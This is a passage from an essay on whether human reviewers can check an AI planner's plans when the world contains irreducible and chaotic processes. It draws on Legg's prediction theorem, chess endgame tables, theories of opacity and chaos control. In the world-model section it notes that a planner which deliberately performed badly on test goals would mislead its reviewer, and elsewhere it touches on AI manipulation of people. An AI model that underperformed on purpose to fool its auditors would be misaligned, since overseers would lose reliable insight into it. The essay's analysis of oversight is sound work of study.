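An advantage in speed also doesn't depend on whether one mind can be smarter than another in general. Stephen Wolfram debated AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (*Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, 2024). In a passage of the transcript quoted in *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, Wolfram doubts that there is a "single index of smart", and gives himself as an example of someone who is good at some things and bad at others. He may be right, but whoever has the faster machine still finishes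 the same simulation of the supply network sooner.

### The simulator is a simplified model

Simulating the supply network looked feasible because each agent took only 10,000 operations to update. Simulating real purchasing managers' brains molecule by molecule would be infeasible, as it was for water. The planner took a shortcut when it wrote the model, before running it, so its speed is an advantage only where that simplification is sound.

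A planner can simulate some processes exactly, without simplifying them, such as rule 30, a piece of software or a game of chess. For these processes, the claim that speed can replace shortcuts holds as it stands. It is much less secure for plans that act on people or the weather.

Casado makes this point in the interview when he says, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." He describes how engineers measured properties of materials, such as their strength under tension, and used the results to simulate exploding cars and aeroplanes hitting buildings. The simulations were very accurate, although nobody had derived them from first principles. But they worked in constrained situations, and similar methods have not lifted the limit on weather forecasts. Casado also says that after 30 years of study, researchers know roughly what turbulence will look like when something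 disturbs two layered liquids of different densities, but can't predict its details.

Shapira replies that acting well in the world does not require simulating its atoms. Nobody can predict how the air in a house will move, but a person who lives there can still walk to the kitchen for a snack. Shapira argues that a capable planner similarly sets aside the parts of the world it can't predict and works with the rest, using a model whose large-scale pieces interact as the real ones do. This is a good answer to Casado's slogan. But if Shapira is right, speed alone is not enough, because the planner also needs a description that leaves out the right things.

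Whether it has found one may depend on the plan. A simple ordering rule, such as restocking when supplies fall below three days' worth, might describe shops very well in ordinary weeks. But in a shortage, managers hear rumours and start hoarding, so the rule fails when the reviewer most needs the simulator to be right. A plan that closes half the warehouses could itself cause such a shortage. Small errors also matter if they accumulate, and a faster machine does not remove them. A rule that overstates the growth of demand by 0.1 percentage points a day will overstate demand by 44 percent after a year.

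Casado gives a more general reason to expect trouble with new situations. Most Google searches repeat common ones, he says, but if each distinct search is counted only once, most are rare. A model can therefore handle nearly everything that happens on a normal day and still meet mostly exceptions when it moves into a new area. Shapira objects that Casado never gives a measure of how different a case must be to count as new, so the claim can't be used to predict anything definite about what AI will be unable to do. That objection is fair against a general claim about AI, but a reviewer of a single simulator can set a measure, such as flagging every simulated week in which stocks fall lower than in any week of the data used to build the model.

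Planners also have a reason to simplify their models too much. Halving the computation per simulated second doubles the number of plans they can compare. In the extreme case, a model predicts the outcome without simulating the steps before it. Wolfram tried a neural network of this kind on the paths of three bodies moving under each other's gravity. According to a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2024), the network did decently when the paths were fairly simple and got steadily worse as they became more complicated. A planner that searched with such a model might choose a plan because the model wrongly predicted that it would work well.

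The reviewer has only one plan to check, so it can use a more detailed model than the planner's. Giving each agent in the supply network ten million operations per update instead of ten thousand would raise the time for a simulated year from five seconds to 88 minutes. A plan that looks good only in the simpler model might then fail. But somebody would first have to know what detail to add, such as how purchasing managers behave when they panic, and more computing power will not supply that knowledge.

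## The view that a model can be accurate and far too large to check

The supply network's simulator was fast, and a person could also read it because somebody had written down the rules its agents followed. A planner's predictive model might instead be a trained neural network with a trillion numerical weights. The planner would still rely on a shortcut, as the parity argument implies it must, but it could use any shortcut that fits in a data centre, even one far too large for a human reviewer to understand.

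Someone who holds this view can accept that the world is full of irreducible processes and that nobody can foresee their results without a shortcut or a faster machine. They dispute only the last step of the parity argument, which is that anyone who has a shortcut has something short enough to share. The neural networks that now forecast the weather are probably an example of a shortcut that works even though nobody could recite it.

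### Reading the weights

The figure of nearly 32,000 years for reading a trillion weights assumed a rate of one weight a second, which is a guess that a published estimate can replace. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected decades of measurements and concluded that people process about 10 bits of information a second, whatever they are doing. An expert typist strikes ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing conveys about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in nearly 12 bits a second.

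Networks commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a trillion weights occupy 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long a person would need to take them in without a break, at four of the rates in the survey.

| Activity | Bits per second | Years for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 103,000 |
| Typing English | 10 | 50,700 |
| Listening to English | 13 | 39,000 |
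| Reading English, at the fastest | 45 | 11,300 |

The last row overstates how fast a person could read a file of weights, which is much more like the binary digits in the first row than like English. People read English quickly because it is redundant, and Zheng and Meister note that typists slow down drastically when copying random characters.

The figure of 10 bits a second is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the serial part of human thought at tens of bits a second, but reading the weights at 50 bits a second would still take about 10,000 years. A more serious problem is that the rate doesn't measure understanding, and a person could read every weight without understanding the model. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second, and the existing estimates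 all come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces.

Ten thousand people could share the reading and finish in about five years, but each would know only one ten-thousandth of the weights, and the network's predictions depend on how the weights act together. Size is much less of an obstacle when a model's parts mean something by themselves. If each of the million agents in the supply network had a hundred settings of its own, a reviewer could compare the settings of a few hundred randomly chosen shops with the real shops instead of reading all 100 million numbers.

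### Legg's theorem

Engineers may build large models only because they haven't found small ones. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came closest to proving that powerful prediction requires a large model.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the first digits of a sequence and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so that only their complexity can limit what they learn.

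A predictor can be much simpler than the sequence it learns to predict. For example, a sequence might consist of a million random digits followed by endless zeros. No program much shorter than a million bits is likely to generate this sequence, but a short program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

But for every predictor there is an infinite sequence on which it gets every digit wrong. The first digit is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, and each later digit is the opposite of its guess given all the digits so far. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

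Suppose a predictor predicts a repeat if the last two digits were the same and alternation if they differed. (It predicts 0 when it has seen fewer than two digits.) It soon predicts 1111… and 1010… correctly. A sequence that defeats it starts with 1, 1, because its first two predictions are 0. It then predicts another 1, so the next digit is 0. The last two digits now differ, so it predicts 1 again, and the next digit is another 0. Continuing this way gives 11001100…, on which every prediction is wrong. A slightly longer predictor would learn that sequence too, but a different sequence would defeat it.

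The program that writes the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the predictor. A predictor that gives probabilities instead of definite guesses can be defeated in the same way, because the program can always write the digit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability.

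To prove the theorem, suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence it fails to learn must then have a complexity greater than n. But that sequence's complexity is at most the predictor's own plus a constant, so the predictor must have a complexity of about n or more.

Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies one whose output agrees with the digits seen so far. For n = 1,000, the predictor's complexity is about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

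Every consistent formal system has a threshold for n above which nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system.

The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one showing that some predictor works for a given n, then prints that predictor. The program has to contain n, but even a million takes only 20 binary digits to write, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor that, by the theorem, has no description much shorter than n bits. That is a contradiction for large n, so the search never succeeds. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.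 The builders of a very general planner would then have to judge it by its record, just as a reviewer would.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to n, while a planner has to deal with only one world. That world may have had a complicated past and still be easy to predict from now on, like the sequence of random digits followed by zeros. The sequences that defeat a predictor are also constructed to do so. A harvest does not act that way, though a rival firm with a copy of the planner's software might.

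Another result in Legg's paper weakens the case further. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This includes rule 30's centre column, which takes about n² steps, and probably anything that a useful simulator could output. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor.

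The short predictor is useless in practice because, given a hundred digits, it runs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for up to about that many steps each. So the theorem doesn't explain why useful models are large, but this predictor suggests one reason is that small models can be too slow.

Legg adds that the same argument works if complexity also counts running time, since flipping a digit adds almost nothing to the total. A predictor that handles every sequence up to a given combined complexity must be about that complex itself, but the complexity can come from its length or its running time. A planner with a deadline has good reason to prefer a longer predictor to a slower one.

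### Chess endgame tables

For decades, chess programs have used endgame tables that are accurate but too large for a person to check. An endgame table lists every position with a small number of pieces, together with the result if both sides play perfectly. In 2018 Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed such tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. A program that uses them always wins from a winning position they cover, and it finds each answer almost instantly. A person taking in 10 bits a second would need about 466,000 years to read them.

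Lichess' *Op1* (2026) adds 63 tebibytes for some eight-piece positions. These make up only 1.3 percent of all legal eight-piece positions, and Lichess does not expect a complete set soon.

Some wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. In one seven-piece position, the defender can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (517 by each side) before White makes a winning capture. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, had already reported a win that took 243 moves. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes an ending with a rook and knight against two knights in which White needs 262 accurate moves to give mate. Grandmasters who play through such wins can see that every move is legal and that White wins in the end, but they can't find a plan or tell what a move deep in the sequence is for.

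People have also struggled with shorter endings. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* recounts that strong players, including the grandmaster Walter Browne, failed to win with a queen against a rook when a database played the defence. In a famous ending between Karpov and Kasparov in 1984, it took about thirty years to establish that a bishop move was the only move that drew. But people can sometimes find a method once they know there is something to look for. The young Peter Leko, who later played for the world championship, worked one out in his head.

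So here is a model that is perfectly accurate and far too large to read. Yet the method that generates it fits in a few lines:

1. List all positions, and mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. All remaining positions are draws.

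Captures and promotions lead to other tables, which the program has to generate first. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see why the method works. The real program is longer because it also compresses the results and divides the work among many processors, but it is open source, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, so a reviewer can read it.

A reviewer could also rerun the program, though the seven-piece tables took Guo five months on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory. If a table records how far away each win is, a much simpler program can check every entry against the positions one move later. At a billion positions a second, this check takes about five days.

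Reading the program can reveal errors that sampling the table would miss. To get every position right in the ending of rook and three pawns against rook and one pawn, the program must first generate 175 other eight-piece endings, because pawns can promote to any of four pieces. If the program let pawns become only queens, it would need just eight, but a few positions would come out wrong. Someone reading the code would quickly notice the missing promotions, even if a check of a thousand random positions had found no errors.

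In the strict sense, the tables have a short description: the program and the rules of chess. Running the program for months produces the 18.4 terabytes. But knowing the program doesn't show even a grandmaster why the hundredth move of a long win is right, just as knowing rule 30's eight bits doesn't show anyone what its billionth row is.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. The code that trains a network can be short, and if the network learns only by playing against itself, that code, the rules of the game and the random numbers used determine all its weights. But correct training code guarantees only that the network was trained as described, while a correct endgame program guarantees that every entry it produces is correct. A network that forecasts an economy also depends on its training data, which no short program generates.

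### Networks without a mechanism

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues that training typically doesn't produce an orderly mechanism that a patient person could find and describe.

Wolfram's evidence comes from very small systems. In one of them, each cell of a grid follows either rule 4 or rule 146, two more of the 256 simplest automaton rules. The task is to choose the rules so that a pattern starting from one black cell survives for exactly 50 steps. Training repeatedly switches the rule at one random place and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. This works, but different random choices lead to different solutions, and most of them look like complicated behaviour that happens to stop at the right time. With simple logic operations in place of the two rules, 50,000 attempted changes produced a grid that came close to computing a given mathematical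 function. Again, Wolfram could not identify a mechanism.

Wolfram argues that irreducibility makes the possible computations so varied that training can nearly always find one by chance that performs the task. There is no reason to expect that computation to make sense to people.

But the survival task also has a solution that anyone can understand. Under rule 4, a single black cell stays where it is for ever. Putting rule 146 at the cell's position at the right step turns it white and ends the pattern. Wolfram points out that training normally fails to find this solution, so an unreadable network is not evidence that the task has no readable solution. Large networks may also differ from these toy grids, and researchers have had some success extracting human-usable knowledge from such networks.

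Wolfram's essay on bigger brains attributes millions of mostly unnamed concepts to networks. These concepts are clusters in the networks' patterns of activity. If somebody named a million of them, a person learning ten a day would need 274 years to learn them all.

Some of these clusters may not need names. Wolfram asks whether they are useful in their own right or only "incidental examples of compression" that matter at one place in one network. A concept without a word may also have a phrase, since the roughly 30,000 common words of a language can form 900 million ordered pairs. Longer descriptions are limited by working memory, which holds perhaps five to seven items in an adult. Researchers can learn how many of a network's concepts have a description short enough to use only by trying to describe them.

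### Opacity and explanation

Philosophers discussed this problem before today's language models existed. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't then know everything relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this. Humphreys thinks this is true of most computer simulations, because no person or group could in practice follow all the steps.

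Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models, noting that neither their users nor their engineers can currently survey the steps behind an output in real time.

On this definition, a network may be as opaque to the planner that uses it as it is to the human reviewer, so the parity argument is partly right. But only the planner can run the network to produce a prediction, and it can do so without knowing what the weights mean.

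Humphreys insists on asking what is possible in practice and not only in principle, and a review that takes 50,700 years is possible only in principle. But Humphreys also accepts that the link between a model and its results would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found an exact formula for a model that now requires simulation. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from people's limitations. If so, a cleverer or better trained reviewer would not remove it.

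In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that some decisions of an advanced AI cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. One example is a network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also affected the decision, and one that includes everything is just a copy of the network.

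That is true of the network as a whole, but explaining a single decision can take much less. Suppose the lender's system adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. If an applicant's unpaid debts subtract 60 points and everything else could add at most 40, the debts are enough to guarantee a refusal. This explanation is short and completely accurate, though it reveals little about how the system treats other applicants. A network that combines its inputs in more complicated ways won't always have such a short explanation for a decision, but Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show how often one is missing.

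Some exact explanations are long. Yampolskiy suggests that a chess program could justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, the full proof contains 177,147 lines of play. A computer can check them immediately, but few people would try.

Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could stick to decisions it knows it can explain, and objects that these would not always be the best ones. A reviewer might accept worse decisions in exchange for explanations. In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, Brcic lists Yampolskiy's results along with others and quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton's general warning that impossibility proofs are often careless about whether they cover every possible method. A demand for complete accuracy has this weakness, because it excludes explanations that omit details but get right everything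 the reviewer needs to know.

### Whether a large model has a small equivalent

Yampolskiy also uses the counting argument that most strings cannot be shortened much, but this applies to strings picked at random, and trained weights are not. Wolfram found that a small network still worked after he rounded its weights to a limited number of levels, so some of the original detail was unnecessary. If a trillion weights worked as well with 4 bits each as with 16, reading the 4-bit version at 10 bits a second would still take about 12,700 years. But there might be a far smaller model, unrelated to the original weights, that makes the same predictions.

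No general method can rule this out, because description length is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute the description length of any string. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose description length is more than a billion bits. The second program would consist of the first program, a loop and the number one billion, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. (If the first program were too long for this, a larger number would work.) The second program would then be a short description of a string that has no short description, which is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

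The same limit applies to proofs. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent formal system, there is a length beyond which nobody can prove within the system that a particular string needs a description that long. Legg's result about unprovable predictors uses the same kind of argument.

The question can be answered in principle if the small model must also be fast. One could run every program of up to 1,000 bits for a fixed time on every relevant input and check whether any matches the large model. But there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ such programs, too many to ever run.

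Showing that a small equivalent exists can be much easier, because producing one is enough. The endgame program, for example, is a small equivalent of 18.4 terabytes of tables. The claim that a planner's trillion weights have no small equivalent may well be true, but the evidence for it would be that nobody has found one. The claim that rule 30 is irreducible rests on the same kind of evidence.

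## The view that a planner steers instead of predicting

A fourth view is that a planner can also steer, by repeatedly observing what has happened and correcting its course, without ever predicting the whole path. This contradicts the parity argument's premise that choosing a plan by its consequences means predicting them. A sailor crossing a bay can't forecast the gusts, but can still expect to reach the far side by adjusting the rudder after each one. If good planners work this way, irreducibility and chaos limit their forecasts much more than their results.

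### Replies to the chaos argument

The clearest statements of this view are replies to the argument that chaos limits even a superintelligence. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that people forecast the weather but also find ways to handle whatever weather arrives. In this reader's view, an intelligent agent predicts what will happen and also acts to make the outcomes it wants more likely.

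Heninger took the point to be that the limits matter more for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, than for an AI that acts. Another reader thought even an oracle could mostly avoid them, because its users would ask for plans instead of forecasts, and it would "come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things."

Heninger calculated in a post on pinball that nobody can predict the ball beyond about twelve bounces. Gwern replies that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and are limited mainly by fatigue. The twelve-bounce limit may be correct, but it doesn't cap a player's score.

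Gwern adds that an agent needs to model only what affects its choices. Suppose one button leads to an environment so chaotic that nobody can predict even its next step, while another gives the largest possible reward. The best policy is always to press the second button, and an agent can learn this without knowing anything about the environment behind the first. Similarly, a government worried about hurricanes could try to predict them months ahead and disrupt the warm air in which they form. Or, without forecasting any particular storm, it could change tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that they stop subsidising holiday homes on the coast.

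An agent that can't avoid an unstable system may still control it by reacting quickly. Gwern treats the speed of control, the quality of prediction and the power of the intervention as substitutes. A tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion, uses fairly simple but very fast control systems to hold plasma that would otherwise disperse within milliseconds. The Ishikawa lab built a robot hand that uses a high-speed camera to win at rock-paper-scissors. The robot doesn't need to model how its opponent thinks, because it can see the opponent's move and respond in time.

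A planner can control some unstable systems without observing them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which can move chaotically when left alone. Vibrating it fast enough forces it into a predictable upright position.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

The logistic map, which turns each number x into the next as rx(1 − x), is chaotic for r = 3.9 as well as for r = 4. At r = 3.9 it has a fixed point x* at about 0.7436, a value that the map leaves unchanged. The fixed point is unstable because each step near it multiplies an error by about −1.9, so a value slightly above x* leads to one nearly twice as far below it. An error of one in a million grows to about 0.1 in 18 steps. After about 21 steps, the value could be almost anywhere in the map's range.

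Now suppose a controller can adjust r a little at each step. It reads x and sets r to x*/(x(1 − x)), which makes the next value equal to x*. If x is 0.001 too high, r only has to rise from 3.90 to 3.91. If the controller's readings are off by up to a millionth, the next value misses x* by up to about two millionths. Each correction uses a new reading, so these errors don't accumulate, and the value stays within about two millionths of x* as long as the controller keeps working.

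Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a method of this kind in 1990. The corrections can be small because the controller acts only when x is already near the fixed point. If it may change r by at most 0.05, it does nothing until x happens to come within about 0.005, which usually takes roughly a hundred steps.

The same example shows how far speed, accuracy and power can make up for one another. The last column gives the longest the controller can go between corrections and still hold the value near x*.

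| Largest error in the readings | Largest change in r | Longest interval between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 13 steps |
| 0.00001 | 0.05 | 9 steps |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 14 steps |

Readings ten times as accurate allow the controller to wait four steps longer, while twice the power gains it only one.

By steering x, the controller creates a shortcut that the uncontrolled process lacked. Anyone can now say where x will be a trillion steps from now, though nobody could otherwise predict it a hundred steps ahead.

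Steering can do the same for a process that seems irreducible. In rule 30, the colour of a new cell depends on the three cells above it, and changing the left one always changes the new cell's colour. A controller that can read those three cells and change one of them before each step can therefore keep the centre cell white forever. It doesn't need to predict the rest of the pattern, for which there is no known shortcut.

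### Losing contact

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post called chaotic systems "steerable systems", because a tiny influence can control them if one knows their rules and current state well enough. Another reader agreed, but "only with ongoing intervention." A chaotic system soon stops behaving as intended once its controller can no longer correct it. In the logistic map, the error could reach 0.1 within 17 steps of the last correction. The controller would then have to wait for the value to return close to the target.

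According to the same thread, a much less intelligent opponent can undo the planner's interventions by reacting faster. Opponents can also base their decisions on random numbers that the planner can neither predict nor influence.

The argument also applies to manipulation. One reader suggests that if chaos in a person's mind meant an AI had to keep renewing its influence, a retreat in nature would be enough to escape it. The reader calls that condition "a big if", and people do sometimes hold a false belief for years without anyone reinforcing it.

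### Whether steering needs a predictive model

The controller of the logistic map does predict, but only one step ahead and only near its target. Another reader in the thread insists that no agent can control more than it can predict. AI Impacts similarly argues that high skill at many tasks requires predicting the results of one's own choices.

But a controller with a single purpose may need very little. An engineer could give it the rule "raise r by ten times the error", which works near x* and would be useless for anything else. A thermostat is similar. A planner that can pursue many goals is a harder case.

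*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a planner must have learned a model of its world. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and that each action leads from the current state to each possible next state with a fixed probability. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

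A goal consists of steps that the agent must achieve in order. For example, a cleaning robot's goal has depth 3 if it must clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot succeeds 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

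The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot must push the door ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. If the door opens on 70 percent of pushes, the chance of at most six openings is 35 percent, so for r = 6 the robot should choose more than six. The chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so for r = 7 it should choose at most seven.

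The investigator can estimate the true probability without looking inside the robot. If the robot is perfect, a switch at that point means that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might switch in a slightly different place, which makes the estimate less precise.

For a transition with true probability p, the theorem guarantees an estimate with an error of at most

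√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of p = 0.5, the best possible agent (δ = 0) and goals of depth n = 51, the error is at most 0.1. Halving that bound requires goals of depth 201. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) on goals up to depth 501 would reveal the probability to within 0.1.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as 1/√n.

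The result is different for agents that pursue only immediate goals, which their first action must achieve. Even if such an agent is perfect, its behaviour can't be used to infer how large the probabilities are. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, so it would choose the same action whether the chances were 60 and 50 percent or 6 and 5 percent. The logistic map's controller is close to this case, since its goal is always the next value. A planner can therefore steer without a general model if it has only immediate goals, but not if it must be good at achieving a wide range of goals that take many steps.

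### Rare and irreversible events

The theorem gives little assurance about rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at n = 51 and δ = 0 is about 0.006, six times the probability. A planner could meet the theorem's conditions while treating a one-in-a-thousand disaster as impossible. Reducing the bound to half the probability would require goals of depth about 8,000. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a limited horizon, or one that sometimes fails, need not learn about unlikely transitions.

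The assumption that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other also excludes irreversible events, which are the consequences a reviewer would most want to know about. A burnt-down warehouse can perhaps be rebuilt, but no action the planner has can bring back an extinct species.

### A one-step model and the long run

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a table of approximate probabilities for what happens one step after each action.

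Knowing what happens in one step doesn't tell a planner what happens in the long run. Rule 30's eight-entry table is a perfect one-step model, but nobody knows a fast way to get from it to the billionth row. Richens and colleagues point out that a one-step model is enough to predict how their kind of world evolves under any policy. That is true in principle, but if the process is irreducible, the planner still has to run the model step by step.

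The goals in the proof don't test whether the planner can do this, because they concern how often one transition succeeds over many separate trials, which a textbook formula gives without simulation. So the theorem can show that a planner encodes the rule of an irreducible process, but not whether it encodes any of the distant consequences.

Small errors in a one-step model can also become large over many steps. Suppose a pump survives each day with probability 0.99. At n = 51 and δ = 0, the theorem allows an error of almost 0.02, so the planner's model might put that probability at 1. The model would then predict that the pump is certain to last a year, when its real chance is 2.6 percent.

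The theorem also doesn't show that a person could read the model. The test world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities, which a person could look through in an afternoon. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and the table for a single action would have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ entries. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour determines these probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan.

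They do think the result could help with safety, because auditors could extract a model from a capable agent in areas that people don't understand well. A reviewer might ask about a few transitions that a plan depends on, like the robot's door. But the theorem's guarantee applies only if the planner does its best on the test goals. A planner that deliberately chose badly on them would mislead the reviewer.

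### Extensions and criticisms

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. This extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. Cifuentes also shows that for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

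The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can do as well by moving at random as by any other method. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, the agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might make the result false, so the theorem may not cover a planner with a deadline.

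In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) weakens the requirement from competence on every goal to good average performance on a set of test goals. Nayebi also covers partly hidden states, where an agent must remember enough of its past to predict the results of the tests. But no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals." Even a perfect model of what each action leads to doesn't, in general, determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. A reviewer who wants to know whether a plan caused a shortage may therefore need more than the recovered model.

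Memory alone doesn't guarantee a full model either. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in. Suppose two factories have identical valves, but the valve must be turned left in one and right in the other. An agent that does well in both has to remember which factory it is in, but its memory needn't contain everything about how the factories work. To recover even the local one-step probabilities, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the agent's memory also supports good predictions on an extra set of one-step test goals.

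A more direct criticism is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider imperfect agents that choose actions from the current state and goal alone. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it makes uniform competence at every depth an unrealistic assumption.

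Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They argue that success in a long task often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website, so errors elsewhere may not matter. For a certified transition with p = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, their bound is just under 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the original theorem. However, their certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so a reviewer can use it only to confirm that an agent understands transitions someone has already measured.

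*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that competent planning over a limited set of actions implies an accurate model of those actions. But the reviewer may need to know about other things. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a representation good enough to rank a particular policy's actions may not be good enough to estimate forces or serve a different objective. A planner could therefore steer deliveries well with a model that doesn't help predict how they affect a town's traffic.

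### Reviewing a plan made of reactions

Some plans become easier to review if the planner avoids relying on unpredictable events. A reviewer doesn't need to forecast hurricanes to judge whether new insurance rules will lead fewer people to build on the coast. The logistic map's controller is just as easy to approve, because its rule fits on one line and anyone can check that it keeps the value near x*.

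But a planner that steers reacts to events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can write down its moves in advance. The same is true of the rock-paper-scissors robot, though that robot is easy to review because its rule fits in one sentence: wait for the opponent's hand, then play what beats it. The reactions of a planner with a trillion weights can't be summed up that way. If it can observe any one of ten things each day, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations over twenty days, and its plan includes a response to each. The reviewer could test a sample of them, but the sample might miss the one that matters. If the planner keeps learning, it may also react differently on the twentieth day than it did in the tests.

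A reviewer who allows only small interventions will often reduce the risk in an ordinary system, but much less in a chaotic one. The sensitivity that lets small corrections hold a chaotic system in place also lets them move it to a different state. A controller that may change r by only 0.05 can still have a large effect on x.

A reviewer who approves a plan by its outcome also checks only the outcomes they thought to specify. The controller that keeps rule 30's centre cell white will pass any test of the centre column, but its changes spread to other cells, where nobody has checked their effects.

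Stopping the planner may be dangerous too. Suppose a planner adjusts a supply network's orders every hour, which lets warehouses keep one day's stock instead of ten. If the reviewer switches it off after a bad decision, shops could run out before people work out how to manage the orders. The reviewer would have to approve a fallback along with the plan, such as keeping enough stock to last the handover.

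A reviewer can also steer by approving a plan for a week, looking at the results and deciding whether to continue. This works if problems grow slowly enough for the reviewer to catch them. If errors grow 1.9-fold every hour, a reviewer who looks once a day will find them about five million times larger than they were the day before.

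## Whether irreducible processes leave usable shortcuts

All four views depend on how common usable shortcuts are. If they are rare, neither the planner nor the reviewer can foresee much of what a plan will do, and the planner has to rely on a faster machine or on steering. If they are common, the planner can choose plans by their consequences even in a world full of irreducible processes. Wolfram thinks there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility, but this doesn't show that usable shortcuts are common, because a pocket may concern something nobody cares about, such as the alternating cell near the edge of rule 30.

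### Simplifying first or running first

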